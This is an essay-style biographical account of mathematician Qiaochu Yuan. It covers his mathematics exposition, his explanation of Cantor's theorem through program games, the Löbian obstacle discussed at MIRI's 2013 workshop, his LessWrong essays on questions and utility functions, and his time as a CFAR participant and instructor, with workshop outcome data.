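# Qiaochu Yuan: mathematics exposition, applied rationality and post-rationalist writing

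## Mathematical training and writing

Qiaochu Yuan has written about mathematics and reasoning and, in later years, about emotion and meaning. While studying at MIT and then UC Berkeley, he became well known online for explaining advanced mathematics on the blog Annoying Precision and on question-and-answer sites. From 2013 he took part in the rationalist community, first as a guest at its workshops and later as a teacher. He then wrote as a post-rationalist, a loose label for people who left or outgrew the community and give more weight to emotion, the body, relationships and meaning.

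The rationalist community is a network of people around LessWrong, a discussion site that opened in 2009, and related blogs. Its members try to reason better, and many worry about a catastrophe from advanced AI. The community includes two nonprofits in Berkeley. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the danger of AI that is smarter than people, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning and self-management in workshops. Yuan posts on LessWrong as Qiaochu_Yuan. Most of his posts there date from 2013 and 2014, with six more in the first three months of 2018. On his profile, he mentions a trial for a job at MIRI and occasional volunteer teaching at CFAR.

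### The blog and the answers

Yuan began with mathematics. nLab, an online encyclopedia of category theory and related fields, lists the subjects of Annoying Precision as algebra, representation theory, combinatorics, "abstract nonsense" and arithmetic. Representation theory studies algebraic structures by letting them act on spaces of vectors, where ordinary matrix calculations apply. "Abstract nonsense" is mathematicians' affectionate name for category theory, which describes mathematical objects by the maps between them and mostly ignores their internal structure. Readers need a good part of an undergraduate mathematics degree to follow most of this material.

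There is demand for such writing even among professionals. According to *User's Guide Project* (2022), which describes an effort to make research in algebraic topology easier to follow, every field of mathematics has some needlessly technical machinery and a gap between what experts know and what newcomers can find written down. The reading it suggests in the meantime includes the blogs of Tim Gowers and Terence Tao, two of the best-known living mathematicians.

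Yuan also answered questions on two sites of the Stack Exchange network. MathOverflow opened in September 2009 for questions at graduate level and beyond, according to Naik's *MathOverflow*. Math StackExchange takes questions at any level, including school algebra. In 2016 the people behind Arbital, a site for collaboratively written explanations, asked Yuan for articles on mathematics. He said he would think about it but made only a few minor edits. In a later comment on the project, he described writing on Math StackExchange as "if anything too easy and addictive".

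Yuan contrasted Arbital with Math StackExchange, where he answers someone's question and soon gets thanks or upvotes. The asker has already chosen the topic, and the question usually shows where they are confused, so he can address that. An Arbital article seemed to him more like a Wikipedia entry, with no particular reader and little credit for the help. He also disliked the idea of writing a long linked sequence. If he wrote only a few parts, his explanations would depend on other people's that he had not checked, and he might have to adopt their framing when he had a better one. Writing all of it would mean keeping every earlier part in mind while imagining a reader he had never met. He thought a request to explain logarithms "for Alice, then for Bob, then for Charlie" would have felt quite different.

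This is his own account of his motives, written some time after the event, but it fits his habits elsewhere. He also gave difficulty choosing a topic as part of the reason he was not writing full posts for the relaunched LessWrong.

On 18 December 2014, the mathematician Tom Leinster announced that Yuan had become a host of the n-Category Café, a group blog on category theory. John Baez, David Corfield and Urs Schreiber created the blog in 2006, according to nLab's *n-Category Café* (2023). In *Welcome, Qiaochu!*, Leinster (2014) introduced Yuan as a Berkeley graduate student whom readers would probably already know from Annoying Precision or from "his very wide and energetic activity at MathOverflow". Tim Campion replied that he had always enjoyed hearing from Yuan elsewhere online, and Todd Trimble and Emily Riehl also welcomed him. Yuan answered that they had all had a big impact on his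 mathematical education and that he was happy to give something back.

The invitation is better evidence of Yuan's standing than the warm replies, because the hosts were letting a graduate student publish on their own blog. People rarely post criticism under a welcome notice. nLab's entry on the torus, the surface of a doughnut, also refers to one of his blog posts, according to an edit note by Antz.

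### Cantor's theorem as a game between programs

One of Yuan's shorter pieces, *Cantor's theorem, the prisoner's dilemma, and the halting problem* (2013), started at a MIRI workshop that April, where he was thinking about programs that play games against each other. He shared it on LessWrong on 30 June, calling it a "cute interpretation" of Cantor's theorem and suggesting that readers might use it to tempt a mathematically inclined friend to a future workshop.

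Cantor's theorem is about the sizes of sets, including infinite ones. For any set X, there are always more ways of answering yes or no for every member of X than there are members of X. More exactly, however one assigns a complete set of answers, f(x), to each member x, at least one complete set of answers is left over.

The proof finds a leftover. Go through the members one at a time, look up what f(x) answers about x itself, and answer the opposite. Write 1 for yes, 0 for no, and f(x)(y) for the answer that f(x) gives about y. The leftover is then

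S(x) = 1 − f(x)(x).

For every member x, exactly one of S and f(x) contains x. So S differs from every f(x), and the assignment misses it. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with a row and a column for each member, S is built by reversing the entries on the diagonal. Many textbooks instead suppose that the assignment misses nothing and derive a contradiction. Paul Crowley, commenting under Yuan's post, recommended the direct version for people who find the theorem hard to believe, since proof by contradiction can itself be confusing.

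In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the program version, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and returns a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

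To apply the theorem to the game, let X be a population of programs and let f(x)(y) be the move that x makes against y, where y may be a copy of x. Cantor's theorem then implies that for any population of programs, there is a rule for choosing a move against each member that no program in the population follows. One such rule is to make the opposite of the move that each program makes against a copy of itself.

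*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against CliqueBot | against FairBot |
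|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| DefectBot | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| CliqueBot | defects | defects | cooperates | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | defects | cooperates |
| Leftover rule | defects | cooperates | defects | defects |

The last row differs from CooperateBot's in the first column, from DefectBot's in the second, from CliqueBot's in the third and from FairBot's in the fourth. Adding a fifth program that follows the rule does not help, because the larger population has its own leftover rule.

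The table's entry for FairBot against FairBot needs an argument, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and it seems they could just as well both defect. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a suitable formal system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof of P, so "if P is provable, then P" follows from the way it works. P is therefore provable, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

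Suppose the population contains every program that always returns a move. A program called Contrary can apply the leftover rule to any member: it takes the opponent's code, runs that code on itself, waits for the move, and plays the other one. But by Cantor's theorem, no member follows the leftover rule, so Contrary is not a member, and there must be some opponent against which it never returns a move. Contrary itself is one such opponent. To find its move against itself, it must first run itself on itself, which requires the same step again, without end. Barasz and colleagues point out the same regress when two programs each try to simulate the other, which is one reason FairBot searches for proofs instead.

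The undecidability of the halting problem then follows with little extra work, the bonus Yuan promised. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, a safer version of Contrary could first use it to check whether the opponent would stop when run on itself. If H reports that it would, Contrary runs the opponent and plays the opposite move. Otherwise, Contrary cooperates. This version always stops, so when it receives its own code, H reports that it will stop, and Contrary plays the opposite of the move it plays. That is impossible, and the only assumption was that H exists, so H does not exist.

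### What readers made of it

On LessWrong, AlexMennen noticed that Yuan had swapped "in" and "not in" in one case of the first proof, and Yuan thanked him. AlexMennen also remarked that Cantor's theorem and Russell's paradox are the same argument. To see this, let X be the collection of all sets and let f(x) be the collection of sets that are members of x. Cantor's argument then constructs the collection of all sets that are not members of themselves. Bertrand Russell asked whether that collection is a member of itself, and either answer implies the other. Yuan guessed that Cantor had missed the paradox mainly because it hadn't occurred to him that there was something to notice. AlexMennen then found that Cantor had noticed the problem in 1899, two years before Russell.

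A commenter called Quinn had a more substantial complaint. The argument never uses the payoffs, so Quinn thought it was "no longer really about the Prisoner's Dilemma" and doubted that it was fair to call the barber paradox (a barber shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves) cluttered by comparison. This seems right, since the argument would work for any game with two moves. When the payoffs are counted, the leftover rule plays very badly, because in the table it cooperates only with DefectBot. The theorem proves that every population lacks some strategy, but it gives no reason to think that anyone would want that strategy.

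The game also makes the diagonal argument seem less contrived. In the usual proof about halting, feeding a program its own code can look like a trick, but in a contest where programs read their opponents' code, a program will eventually play a copy of itself. The four-program table also avoids infinity, which may help persuade doubters, though it is unclear whether the game has ever done so. Lipton (2011), in *what if cantors proof is wrong*, calls Cantor's proof "short, brilliant, important, and yet not believed by some" and wonders why. When a reader asked Yuan that question, he said he did not know, but guessed that people may resent mathematicians telling them they can't do something.

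None of the underlying mathematics was new in 2013, and Yuan did not present it as new. The path from Cantor to the halting problem is standard teaching material, and *Uncomputability in CPSC421/501*, a set of university course notes, also follows it, using "self-referencing" and "negation". The general theorem behind it is William Lawvere's, from 1969. If φ assigns to each member a of a set A a function φ(a) from A to a set B, and every function from A to B is φ(a) for some a, then every function g from B to B has a fixed point, a value that g leaves unchanged. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* states this in the language of categories. In the case of sets, the function that sends each a to g(φ(a)(a)) must be φ(p) for some p. Applying it to p gives φ(p)(p) = g(φ(p)(p)), so φ(p)(p) is a fixed point of g.

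Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" changes both, so no complete assignment exists, which is Cantor's theorem again. Milewski (2019), in *fixed points and diagonal arguments*, makes the same point for programmers, using a function that flips true and false. The general version also accounts for Contrary. Once "never answers" counts as a third outcome, it is a fixed point of the swap, and it is the outcome when Contrary plays itself.

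The piece explains known results well, but good explanations are weak evidence of research ability. *A Primer of Mathematical Writing, Second Edition* (2016), counts it as an advantage of blogs that they need not meet scholarly publication standards or suit any journal, but this also means that nobody has to check whether a post contains anything new. An explainer also starts with a theorem that someone else has proved, while a researcher often does not know whether a statement is true and may spend a year finding out that it isn't. Yuan's blog and answers are evidence that he read widely and understood the mathematics deeply enough to rebuild a proof in new terms, but they don't show how well he would have done at finding theorems of his own. Exposition and research do sometimes overlap, and the *Primer* mentions important problems that participants in mathematics blogs solved together in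 the comments.

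## The 2013 MIRI workshop and his LessWrong arguments

Yuan began thinking about programs that play games at an April 2013 workshop, the second that MIRI held on "Logic, Probability, and Reflection". Reflection means reasoning about one's own reasoning. Four people attended the first workshop, in November 2012: Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. They found a form of probabilistic logic that avoids many of the classical paradoxes of self-reference. MIRI scheduled the second workshop for 3 to 24 April to continue this work and to study how an agent that can reason about itself should make decisions.

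For the first part, from 3 to 11 April, MIRI listed the original four and eight newcomers: Yuan and Critch from UC Berkeley, Armstrong and Dewey from Oxford, Steinhardt and Taylor from Stanford, Fallenstein from the University of Vienna, and LaVictoire from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The original four were to continue alone from 12 April.

MIRI was also recruiting. According to its *2013 in Review*, it wanted to try as many open problems as possible in April, with as many people as possible, to learn who was likely to contribute later. The review reported the most progress on three problems and credited that work to Christiano, LaVictoire and Fallenstein. It did not credit Yuan with a result. At the end of the year, MIRI expected to hire two of the 35 researchers who had attended its 2013 workshops. On his profile, Qiaochu_Yuan mentions a job trial for the "machine learning living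 library position at MIRI", but he gives no date, so it is unclear whether the workshop was connected to the trial.

In June 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff released a draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Yudkowsky had brought an earlier draft to the April workshop in Berkeley and changed it heavily because of the progress made there. The paper is about AI systems that build other AI systems like themselves, and about a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle, which Yuan later explained briefly.

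### The Löbian obstacle

The mathematician John Baez attended a later MIRI workshop and wrote about Löb's theorem on Google+. Timothy Gowers asked whether anyone could give "the merest of hints" about what the theorem had to do with AI, and Yuan answered with a toy model.

Suppose an AI has a goal, G, and takes an action only once it has proved that the action achieves G. It can build a smarter successor that works the same way, but only if it first proves that doing so achieves G. It can't check the successor's future actions one at a time, because the successor will think of actions that the original AI hasn't. It therefore needs a general guarantee that if the successor proves that an action achieves G, the action does achieve G.

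Let C be the statement "action A achieves G", and write □C for "C is provable" in the formal system that both AIs use. Yuan's example of such a system was PA, a standard set of axioms for arithmetic. The guarantee for action A is then □C → C. Löb's theorem, which made two copies of FairBot cooperate, is less helpful here. With ⊢ for "the system proves", it reads:

if ⊢ □C → C, then ⊢ C.

So the AI can prove the guarantee for A only if it can already prove that A achieves G. Yuan wrote that the AI must then already do the work intended for its smarter successor, and that it's hard to see why it should build the successor.

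For example, let C be "2 = 1". The guarantee becomes "if the system proves that 2 = 1, then 2 = 1". If the system is consistent, it never proves that 2 = 1, so the guarantee is true. But it can't prove the guarantee, because by Löb's theorem it would then also prove that 2 = 1. An AI that relies on this system therefore can't prove that its successor will never act on a false theorem, even if the successor is an exact copy.

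Löb's theorem applies only when the system can prove □C → C, and it isn't enough for □C → C to be true. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* shows how easy this is to miss with a puzzle that mistakenly treats the theorem as the formula (□C → C) → C. A few plausible steps then lead to the conclusion that every unprovable statement is true, so that 2 = 1.

On LessWrong, a commenter thought that Yuan's answer "seems off". The commenter wrote that being able to prove something is different from finding useful things to prove, and that the real obstacle is that a system which can prove that whatever it proves is true must be inconsistent. The first point is fair about research, where choosing what to prove is much of the work, but it doesn't solve the problem for the AI in the toy model. The usual proof of Löb's theorem is a recipe for turning a proof of □C → C into a proof of C, so an AI with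 the guarantee for a particular action could produce the proof about that action by routine steps. The commenter's second point follows from the same theorem. Yuan considered one action at a time, but a system that proved the guarantee for every statement would prove it for "2 = 1", and would therefore prove that 2 = 1.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains a partial way out, which is that an agent can formally trust another agent whose reasoning system is strictly weaker than its own. This is a poor basis for self-improvement, because each generation would have to use a weaker system than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle for agents that reason by logic alone, but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities, as any real-world agent would have to.

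### Whether real systems would meet it

Nobody at MIRI thought that a real AI would look like the toy model. Yudkowsky wrote that the paper's content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared the work to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Nobody could build such a player, but he thought anyone who understood chess should be able to describe one.

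He cared about proof because small risks add up when an AI rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite has an independent chance p of ruining the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive n rewrites is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving a million rewrites. A valid proof from true axioms adds no such risk at each step.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the Stanford participants in April, set out his doubts in the comments on *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a late 2013 post by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. Steinhardt wrote that people predict their own future behaviour well enough without solving any Löbian problem, and that he had seen no argument for why AI should be different. He added that programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs, although no method can do so for every program. If MIRI thought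 such limits would matter for a human-level AI, he argued, it should explain why the existing tools and their successors would fail.

Christiano replied first. He agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of Christiano's result on probabilistic logic, but he thought Steinhardt had missed the point. Christiano argued that people seem to reason that their decisions are good because their beliefs match reality, and that nobody had a formal account of how such reasoning could work. He found this interesting whether or not predicting oneself is hard in practice.

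Benja Fallenstein, who had worked on the obstacle in April, wrote the longer reply. Steinhardt had suggested that an AI could accept only changes with a proof of safety. Fallenstein answered that MIRI had started with exactly this idea. A person looking at such an AI would conclude that it will stay safe, since whatever it proves safe is safe. But that conclusion relies on the guarantee □C → C, which the AI can't use when it reasons about its successor. Current tools avoid the problem by examining a program's code in detail. The first AI in a long chain couldn't do this for the millionth, because the millionth would use design principles that the first doesn't understand.

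I find Fallenstein's answer persuasive about the logic and much less so about its relevance.

The argument assumes an AI that rewrites itself many times and needs near certainty each time. When Steinhardt asked for a concrete case, Fallenstein could offer only toy models, because nobody could write down a real AI of that kind. The leading systems of 2026 are trained neural networks that don't require proofs before acting, and Steinhardt has therefore been right so far on the practical question.

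A follow-on project aimed to build this kind of reflection into theorem-proving software. Nate Soares of MIRI described the project as "slow going" in a 2016 document from Open Philanthropy, a funder of MIRI. MIRI has since made public communication and policy its priority, and now argues for an international halt to the development of dangerous AI.

### Questions that nobody chose

Yuan posted *Privileging the Question* on 29 April 2013, less than three weeks after the first part of the workshop ended. The title adapts "privileging the hypothesis", LessWrong's name for singling out one explanation before there is evidence to favour it. Yuan thought people do the same with questions. His examples were whether gay marriage should be legal, whether Congress should pass stricter gun control laws and whether immigration policy should change. He argued that news organisations raise whatever brings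 in the most views and academics often study what interests their advisers or is easy to publish, so neither reliably finds the most important questions.

These questions take time and attention away from others, and people may not feel that anything is wrong. A person can reason carefully about gun control for years without asking how the subject came up. Yuan's remedy was to ask, "What do I plan on doing with an answer to this question?" He found that for the worst questions the answer was often "nothing" or "signaling", which means showing other people what sort of person one is. When a reader asked what harm these questions do, he mentioned gay rights activists who think that the marriage debate leaves too little attention for bullying and job security.

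The essay also retells a story by the mathematician Richard Hamming, who asked chemists at Bell Labs why they weren't working on the important problems of their field. One commenter said the right reply to Hamming is "comparative advantage", because ten chemists working on the most important problem and ninety on lesser ones will advance chemistry further than a hundred on the same problem. Yuan was torn, because his own advantage was in mathematics but he wasn't convinced he should spend his life on it, and he worried that the argument gave him an excuse not to branch out. He ended by distinguishing the advantage a person obviously has now from one they could develop.

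The chemists' defence doesn't refute most of the essay, since someone who chooses a problem by comparative advantage still has a reason for choosing it. Another commenter's point about curiosity is harder to answer. People often can't say what they will do with an answer until they have it, and universities exist partly because questions that look useless sometimes turn out to matter. Yuan accepted this and added an exception for intellectual curiosity. Without it, his own piece on Cantor's theorem two months later would have failed the test.

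A reader then asked why political questions shouldn't get the same exception. Yuan doubted that people were really curious about gay marriage or gun control. Someone replied with a list of things they did want to know, such as when prohibition reduces the use of a product, and Yuan suggested discussing those general questions instead. His advice is sensible, but the exception still weakens the test. People absorbed in the news usually feel curious about it, so the test now depends on judging one's own motives accurately, which is difficult in the cases that worried him.

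One of his examples, immigration policy, was also doubtful. A commenter on *Privileging the Question* argued that it is unusually important, because looser borders could greatly help people outside the United States at little cost. News organisations can pick an important question for a bad reason. Yuan's test is most useful for prompting people to reconsider where their attention goes, and it can't show by itself that a question is unimportant.

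### Ethics without a utility function

In June 2014, Yuan posted *Against utility functions*, which asked LessWrong to stop using utility functions in discussions of human ethics. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that an agent's preferences can be described as seeking the highest expected number. Yuan thought the idea was at best an occasionally useful metaphor. At worst, he wrote, people came to believe that they knew their own utility function and made bizarre claims about what they should therefore do, or even acted on those claims. He noted that LessWrong's founding essays had introduced utility functions to help people reason about AI, not about themselves.

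*Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, an earlier LessWrong post, had already accepted utility functions for designing AI and questioned their use for people. Yuan's essay was only a few paragraphs long and contained no examples. When a reader asked for some, he pointed to a recent comment about utilitarianism that didn't mention utility functions. Yuan said he suspected that LessWrong readers were drawn to utilitarianism because they thought utility functions were unavoidable, but he acknowledged that he might be mistaken.

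The most serious objection rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Take someone who can compare any two gambles, never prefers in a circle, and doesn't reverse a preference when the same extra possibility is mixed into both gambles. With one further technical condition, the theorem says that there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher value of

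p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …,

where the p's are the probabilities of the outcomes o. If u is 1 for winning $100 and 0 for winning $10, a 90% chance of the larger prize scores 0.9 and an 80% chance scores 0.8. A commenter concluded that a utility function is "more than a metaphor", because any consistent set of preferences must have one.

Yuan replied that the theorem depends on hidden assumptions that fail in practice. People don't know probabilities or utilities to arbitrary precision, can't always calculate them in time, and don't make a single plan for the rest of their lives. Another commenter correctly answered that these are assumptions about an agent that calculates with its utility function, and that the theorem itself doesn't require them. A third commenter explained that planning as one goes is mathematically equivalent to choosing one large plan at the start, with an instruction for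 everything one might learn.

But equivalence is little help to a person, as that commenter also recognised. Suppose someone will make five yes-or-no observations and choose between two actions after each. A complete plan has to cover 62 situations, and there are 2⁶², or more than four quintillion, such plans. Yuan answered that people don't do this, even approximately. He cared about the practical guidance a theory of ethics gives people, and a theory they can't calculate with gives them little.

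Other readers defended consistency with the Dutch book argument. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange, an orange to a pear and a pear to an apple might pay a penny for each of three swaps and end up with the original fruit. Yuan said an easy defence is to refuse bets from people one doesn't trust. A commenter pointed out that people can also do this to themselves by spending effort on decisions that leave them where they started. Yuan replied that someone who is wrong about their values and becomes consistent will be consistently wrong, so "inconsistency can be a hedge against making extremely bad decisions."

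Someone who decides that only money matters, for example, will do less damage if they still sometimes give up work to see friends. But inconsistency also gets in the way of good decisions, so the hedge is worthwhile only when the risk of a serious mistake about one's values is high. Yuan evidently thought it was, and his distrust of explicit reasoning grew in later years. The theorem doesn't contradict him on this point, because it proves that consistent people have a utility function but doesn't identify it.

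His proposal to drop the term was harder to defend. One commenter argued that LessWrong couldn't define its ideal of rational choice without utility functions, and that it would be better to warn people that having the wrong values is often worse than being irrational. Such a warning would address the danger Yuan described and keep the concept for the cases where it works. Abram Demski's later *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* is also narrower than Yuan's proposal, since it stays close to standard expected utility theory and rejects only one view of what utility functions are.

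## From CFAR participant to instructor

Yuan came to CFAR before he came to MIRI. In January 2013, three months before the workshop on logic, CFAR co-founder Anna Salamon invited him to a workshop on applied rationality. By the end of that year, a workshop lasted four and a half days and cost $3,900, according to a CFAR fundraising post. Classes started early, and people often talked late into the night.

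In 2013 Yuan taught at CFAR's July workshop and at SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, a camp for high-school students with top national rankings in mathematics competitions. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both been at MIRI's April workshop, organised the camp with CFAR, according to *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*. Some SPARC classes are mathematical and others are like CFAR's own (CFAR, 2017), so Yuan was suited to both kinds. He later volunteered as an instructor and mentor, and in 2017 he joined a group that CFAR trained to run whole workshops.

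### Motives and stress

Yuan posted *Thoughts on the January CFAR workshop* within weeks of attending. Four of the six general lessons he drew are about the body, other people or the emotions, subjects that became much more important in his later writing. For example, he thought of emotions as data. Someone who learns that something reliably makes them angry can remove it from their surroundings.

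Another lesson was that people can't discover their real motives by introspection alone, so he described an indirect method. Someone who believes they do X mainly to bring about Y imagines that Y has already happened and asks whether they would still feel like doing X. For example, a food bank volunteer might believe she goes mainly so that everyone in town has enough to eat. If she imagines that everyone already does and still wants to go on Saturday, she may also be going to see her friends.

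The exercise could help people apply the test for questions that Yuan published that April, which requires them to judge their own motives accurately. But it still relies on introspection, since the volunteer has to report how she would feel in an imaginary world. It is also better at finding a motive she has overlooked than at ruling out the one she started with, because she can easily have both.

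The "againstness" unit taught people to notice and release a feeling that comes with stress. The sympathetic nervous system prepares the body to fight or flee, and the parasympathetic nervous system calms it. Both are always active, but Yuan wrote that when the sympathetic system dominates, it feels unpleasant and can prevent people from thinking explicitly about what is in someone else's mind. "Againstness" is the feeling that goes with this state, such as anger at the other person in a heated argument.

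When a reader asked for techniques, Yuan copied the steps from the worksheet. The first is gratitude for a bad situation as a chance to practise. If the stress involves another person, one works out why their behaviour seems sensible to them, then tries to see them as a fellow human and wish them well. The physical steps are to straighten the spine with the shoulders back and the belly exposed, breathe deeply and low, and relax the hands, arms, shoulders and eyes.

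In class, the instructors put participants under stress in various ways so that they could practise the techniques. Valentine Smith, who taught the unit, judged how well the techniques were working by looking at participants' bodies for signs of stress, such as hunched shoulders, tense muscles and arms held over the belly. Yuan thought these signs were hard to notice in oneself, which made it difficult to practise alone. He had already used gratitude and the physical steps several times and found them reasonably effective, but had not tried the other two much. Yuan mentions no check on Smith's judgement, such as a heart-rate monitor.

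### A year later

A reader of the first review asked Yuan to report back in a year, and he did so in February 2014 in *The January 2013 CFAR workshop*. His report is a little more trustworthy than an ordinary testimonial because the reader requested it before anyone knew how things would turn out.

Yuan thought the workshop had had a large and lasting positive effect on his life, although he still used very few of the techniques. He had tried quite a few in the following months, but found many of them a chore and dropped most. He didn't think this mattered much, since people lose little by trying a technique that fails and can gain a lot from one that works.

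The main exception was the "next action", an idea from the productivity system Getting Things Done. Yuan's example was the to-do item "Do my taxes", which is too vague and too big, so people put it off and come to dislike even thinking about it. The technique is to write down the next physical step instead, such as "Find tax forms and put them on desk". The taxes take just as long, but it is now obvious how to start.

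He had also begun to record in a spreadsheet what he was doing every half hour, because he could not remember how he had spent hours of his time. At first he rated only productivity, but this made him feel too guilty about relaxing, so he began to count intention as well. He marked a half-hour green if he had intentionally read a paper, yellow if he had split it between a problem set and Facebook, and red if he had mindlessly browsed the internet when he had meant to work. If he had intentionally played a video game, he left it uncoloured. He learned from the log that classes, commuting and meals took up more of his time than he had thought, leaving less under his direct control.

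Yuan thought the more important changes were in his attitudes. He had seen himself as good at mathematics but absent-minded about practical things, and had used this as an excuse not to think hard about them. At the workshop he realised, "on a gut level", that he could use his brain for something other than mathematics. He gave the example of a slow bathroom drain he had fixed on the day he was writing the report, in 2014. He would once have given up after cleaning the strainer, but this time he cleared the drain with the handle of a plunger.

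He warned readers not to expect the same results. He lived near CFAR, had visited at least one more workshop, went to the community's social events and had taught the material. All of this reinforced what he had learned, and a typical participant might have none of it. Teaching for CFAR also gave him more reason than most participants to think well of it.

### Techniques or company

One commenter concluded that Yuan had benefited less from the techniques than from "being around intelligent, intentional, like-minded people", and that this was probably not CFAR's aim. Salamon replied that it was exactly CFAR's aim, and that it seemed to happen much more at workshops than when people spent a similar amount of time with similarly intelligent people elsewhere.

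She compared the techniques to a first programming language. Students practice particular commands, but they also learn to think like programmers, which is harder to describe but shows when they learn their next language faster. She said CFAR's instructors used a "soup" of the techniques' components rather than the techniques as they taught them. They combined this with an intuitive expectation that problems can be solved and that impressive skills are made of simple parts.

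The commenter accepted this, and Yuan added a note to his post sending readers to Salamon's reply. He pointed out that he had been around intelligent people for much of his life, but that until recently most of them hadn't thought about developing techniques for living. He also said that much of the change took place in System 1, meaning fast, intuitive thinking, rather than in the slow, deliberate thinking of System 2. He returned to a similar division in 2018 in *Are you the rider or the elephant?*

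Yuan had already had plenty of intelligent company at MIT and Berkeley, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. But he may still have needed the company of people who were trying to change how they lived. A weakness of Salamon's reply is that it lets CFAR count a technique as useful even if everyone stops using it. But if her comparison is right, people should pick up new techniques more easily after a workshop, and that can be checked.

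Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* surveyed people who attended CFAR workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, about a week before the workshop and again about a year after it. Of the 196 who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second.

| | Before the workshop | About a year later | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or heard about a new technique | every 5.7 days | every 6.7 days | no |
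| Tried a new technique | every 30 days | every 22 days | yes |
| Found a technique that helped | every 98 days | every 59 days | yes |
| Share of tried techniques that helped | 31% | 39% | yes |

Participants heard about new techniques no more often than before, but they tried more of them and had more success with those they tried, as one would expect from Salamon's comparison. Their social support, their satisfaction with their social lives and how often they had certain useful conversations did not change significantly, so it seems unlikely that they had simply gained better company for the rest of the year. The company at the workshop could still have caused the change. Keys counted friendships, chance conversations and a new self-image among the workshop's possible effects, and did not try to separate them from the effects of the classes.

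Of the 24 measures in the study's summary, 13 improved significantly, while chance alone would usually produce one or two such results. Most of the improvements were modest. Conscientiousness rose by 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the middle of the original group to about its 59th percentile. Income and working hours did not change significantly.

The study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and keep them away for a year. Keys argued that the participants probably wouldn't have improved so much without the workshop, since conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year at their age. People who didn't benefit may have ignored the second survey. If nobody who ignored it had changed, the true effects would be 69% of the reported ones. But when CFAR pressed participants from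 the last two workshops until 88% had answered, their average improvement was the same as for the whole sample.

Self-rating is a harder problem. The two largest improvements were in working on projects effectively (0.45) and in finding emotions helpful (0.41). Keys advised putting less weight on the answers about emotions and about planning for obstacles (part of the project measure), because the workshop taught people which answers were desirable. The same doubt applies to the figures on techniques, since a workshop about techniques could easily make people quicker to say that one had helped.

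One question did have a right answer. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop, 34% of participants answered correctly. Afterwards, 43% of a different group did, but the difference was not significant.

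An earlier trial, in 2012, did have a control group, comparing 15 randomly admitted applicants with 17 others. A year later, CFAR found no visible upward trend in income, happiness or exercise, but significant gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve problems. These two gains have the best support because the later study also found them, though CFAR acknowledged that the 2012 trial had many more negative results.

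Yuan's workshop fell between the two studies, so neither includes him. To settle the argument between Salamon and the commenter, CFAR would have needed a group that spent the same days with the same people but took no classes. Salamon later became less confident about what CFAR had achieved, writing in *Comment reply* (2022) that it had made less progress than one might have hoped toward a real art of rationality that helps people with problems such as the danger from AI.

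### The Seattle workshop

In May 2017 Yuan posted *CFAR workshop with new instructors in Seattle, 6/7-6/11*, announcing CFAR's first workshop in that city. He was one of the new instructors, who would teach in place of CFAR's core instructors. They were twelve alumni who had gone through an experimental training program and then practised at five workshops that spring. In Seattle they handled everything from outreach and logistics to curriculum design, while Salamon and a colleague attended as participants.

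The 18 participants rated the workshop 9.33 out of 10 overall, slightly above CFAR's usual 9.20, according to a CFAR (2017) newsletter. They rated the classes below average (8.22 against 8.57) but time with the staff outside class above average (9.53 against 9.14). These ratings give some support to the commenter's argument about company, but only as an account of what people enjoy, because CFAR collected them too early to measure lasting effects.

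### Paper and mathematics

After his first workshop, Yuan resolved to write much more down because paper, unlike his head, isn't limited by working memory. Five years later he still often ignored the giant pad of paper he kept on his desk for this. In *Paper Trauma*, from January 2018, he noted that even CFAR instructors sometimes needed prodding to use paper in a difficult conversation. He guessed that people dislike paper because school forced them to use it for homework and tests. The post ends with encouragement such as "Nobody is going to grade you," written in short lines almost like a poem.

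A commenter who had been homeschooled doubted the explanation. They loved using paper and had no bad memories of it, but often forgot to use it or didn't get around to fetching any. Yuan replied that he had worked with a workshop participant who had a strong aversion to writing on paper, and that he suspected many people had a milder one. The commenter found this persuasive, but one participant is little evidence for a general explanation. Other readers said they type much faster than they write, which is a reason to avoid paper regardless of what happened at school.

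Yuan then explained that he hadn't written the post to gather evidence. He thought some problems might be solved by "basically blasting people with poetry" instead of by an explanation, and he was trying this out. A reader can benefit from the post even if its theory about school is wrong. But this makes the theory hard to correct, since people who feel better about paper after reading the post may conclude that school caused the problem.

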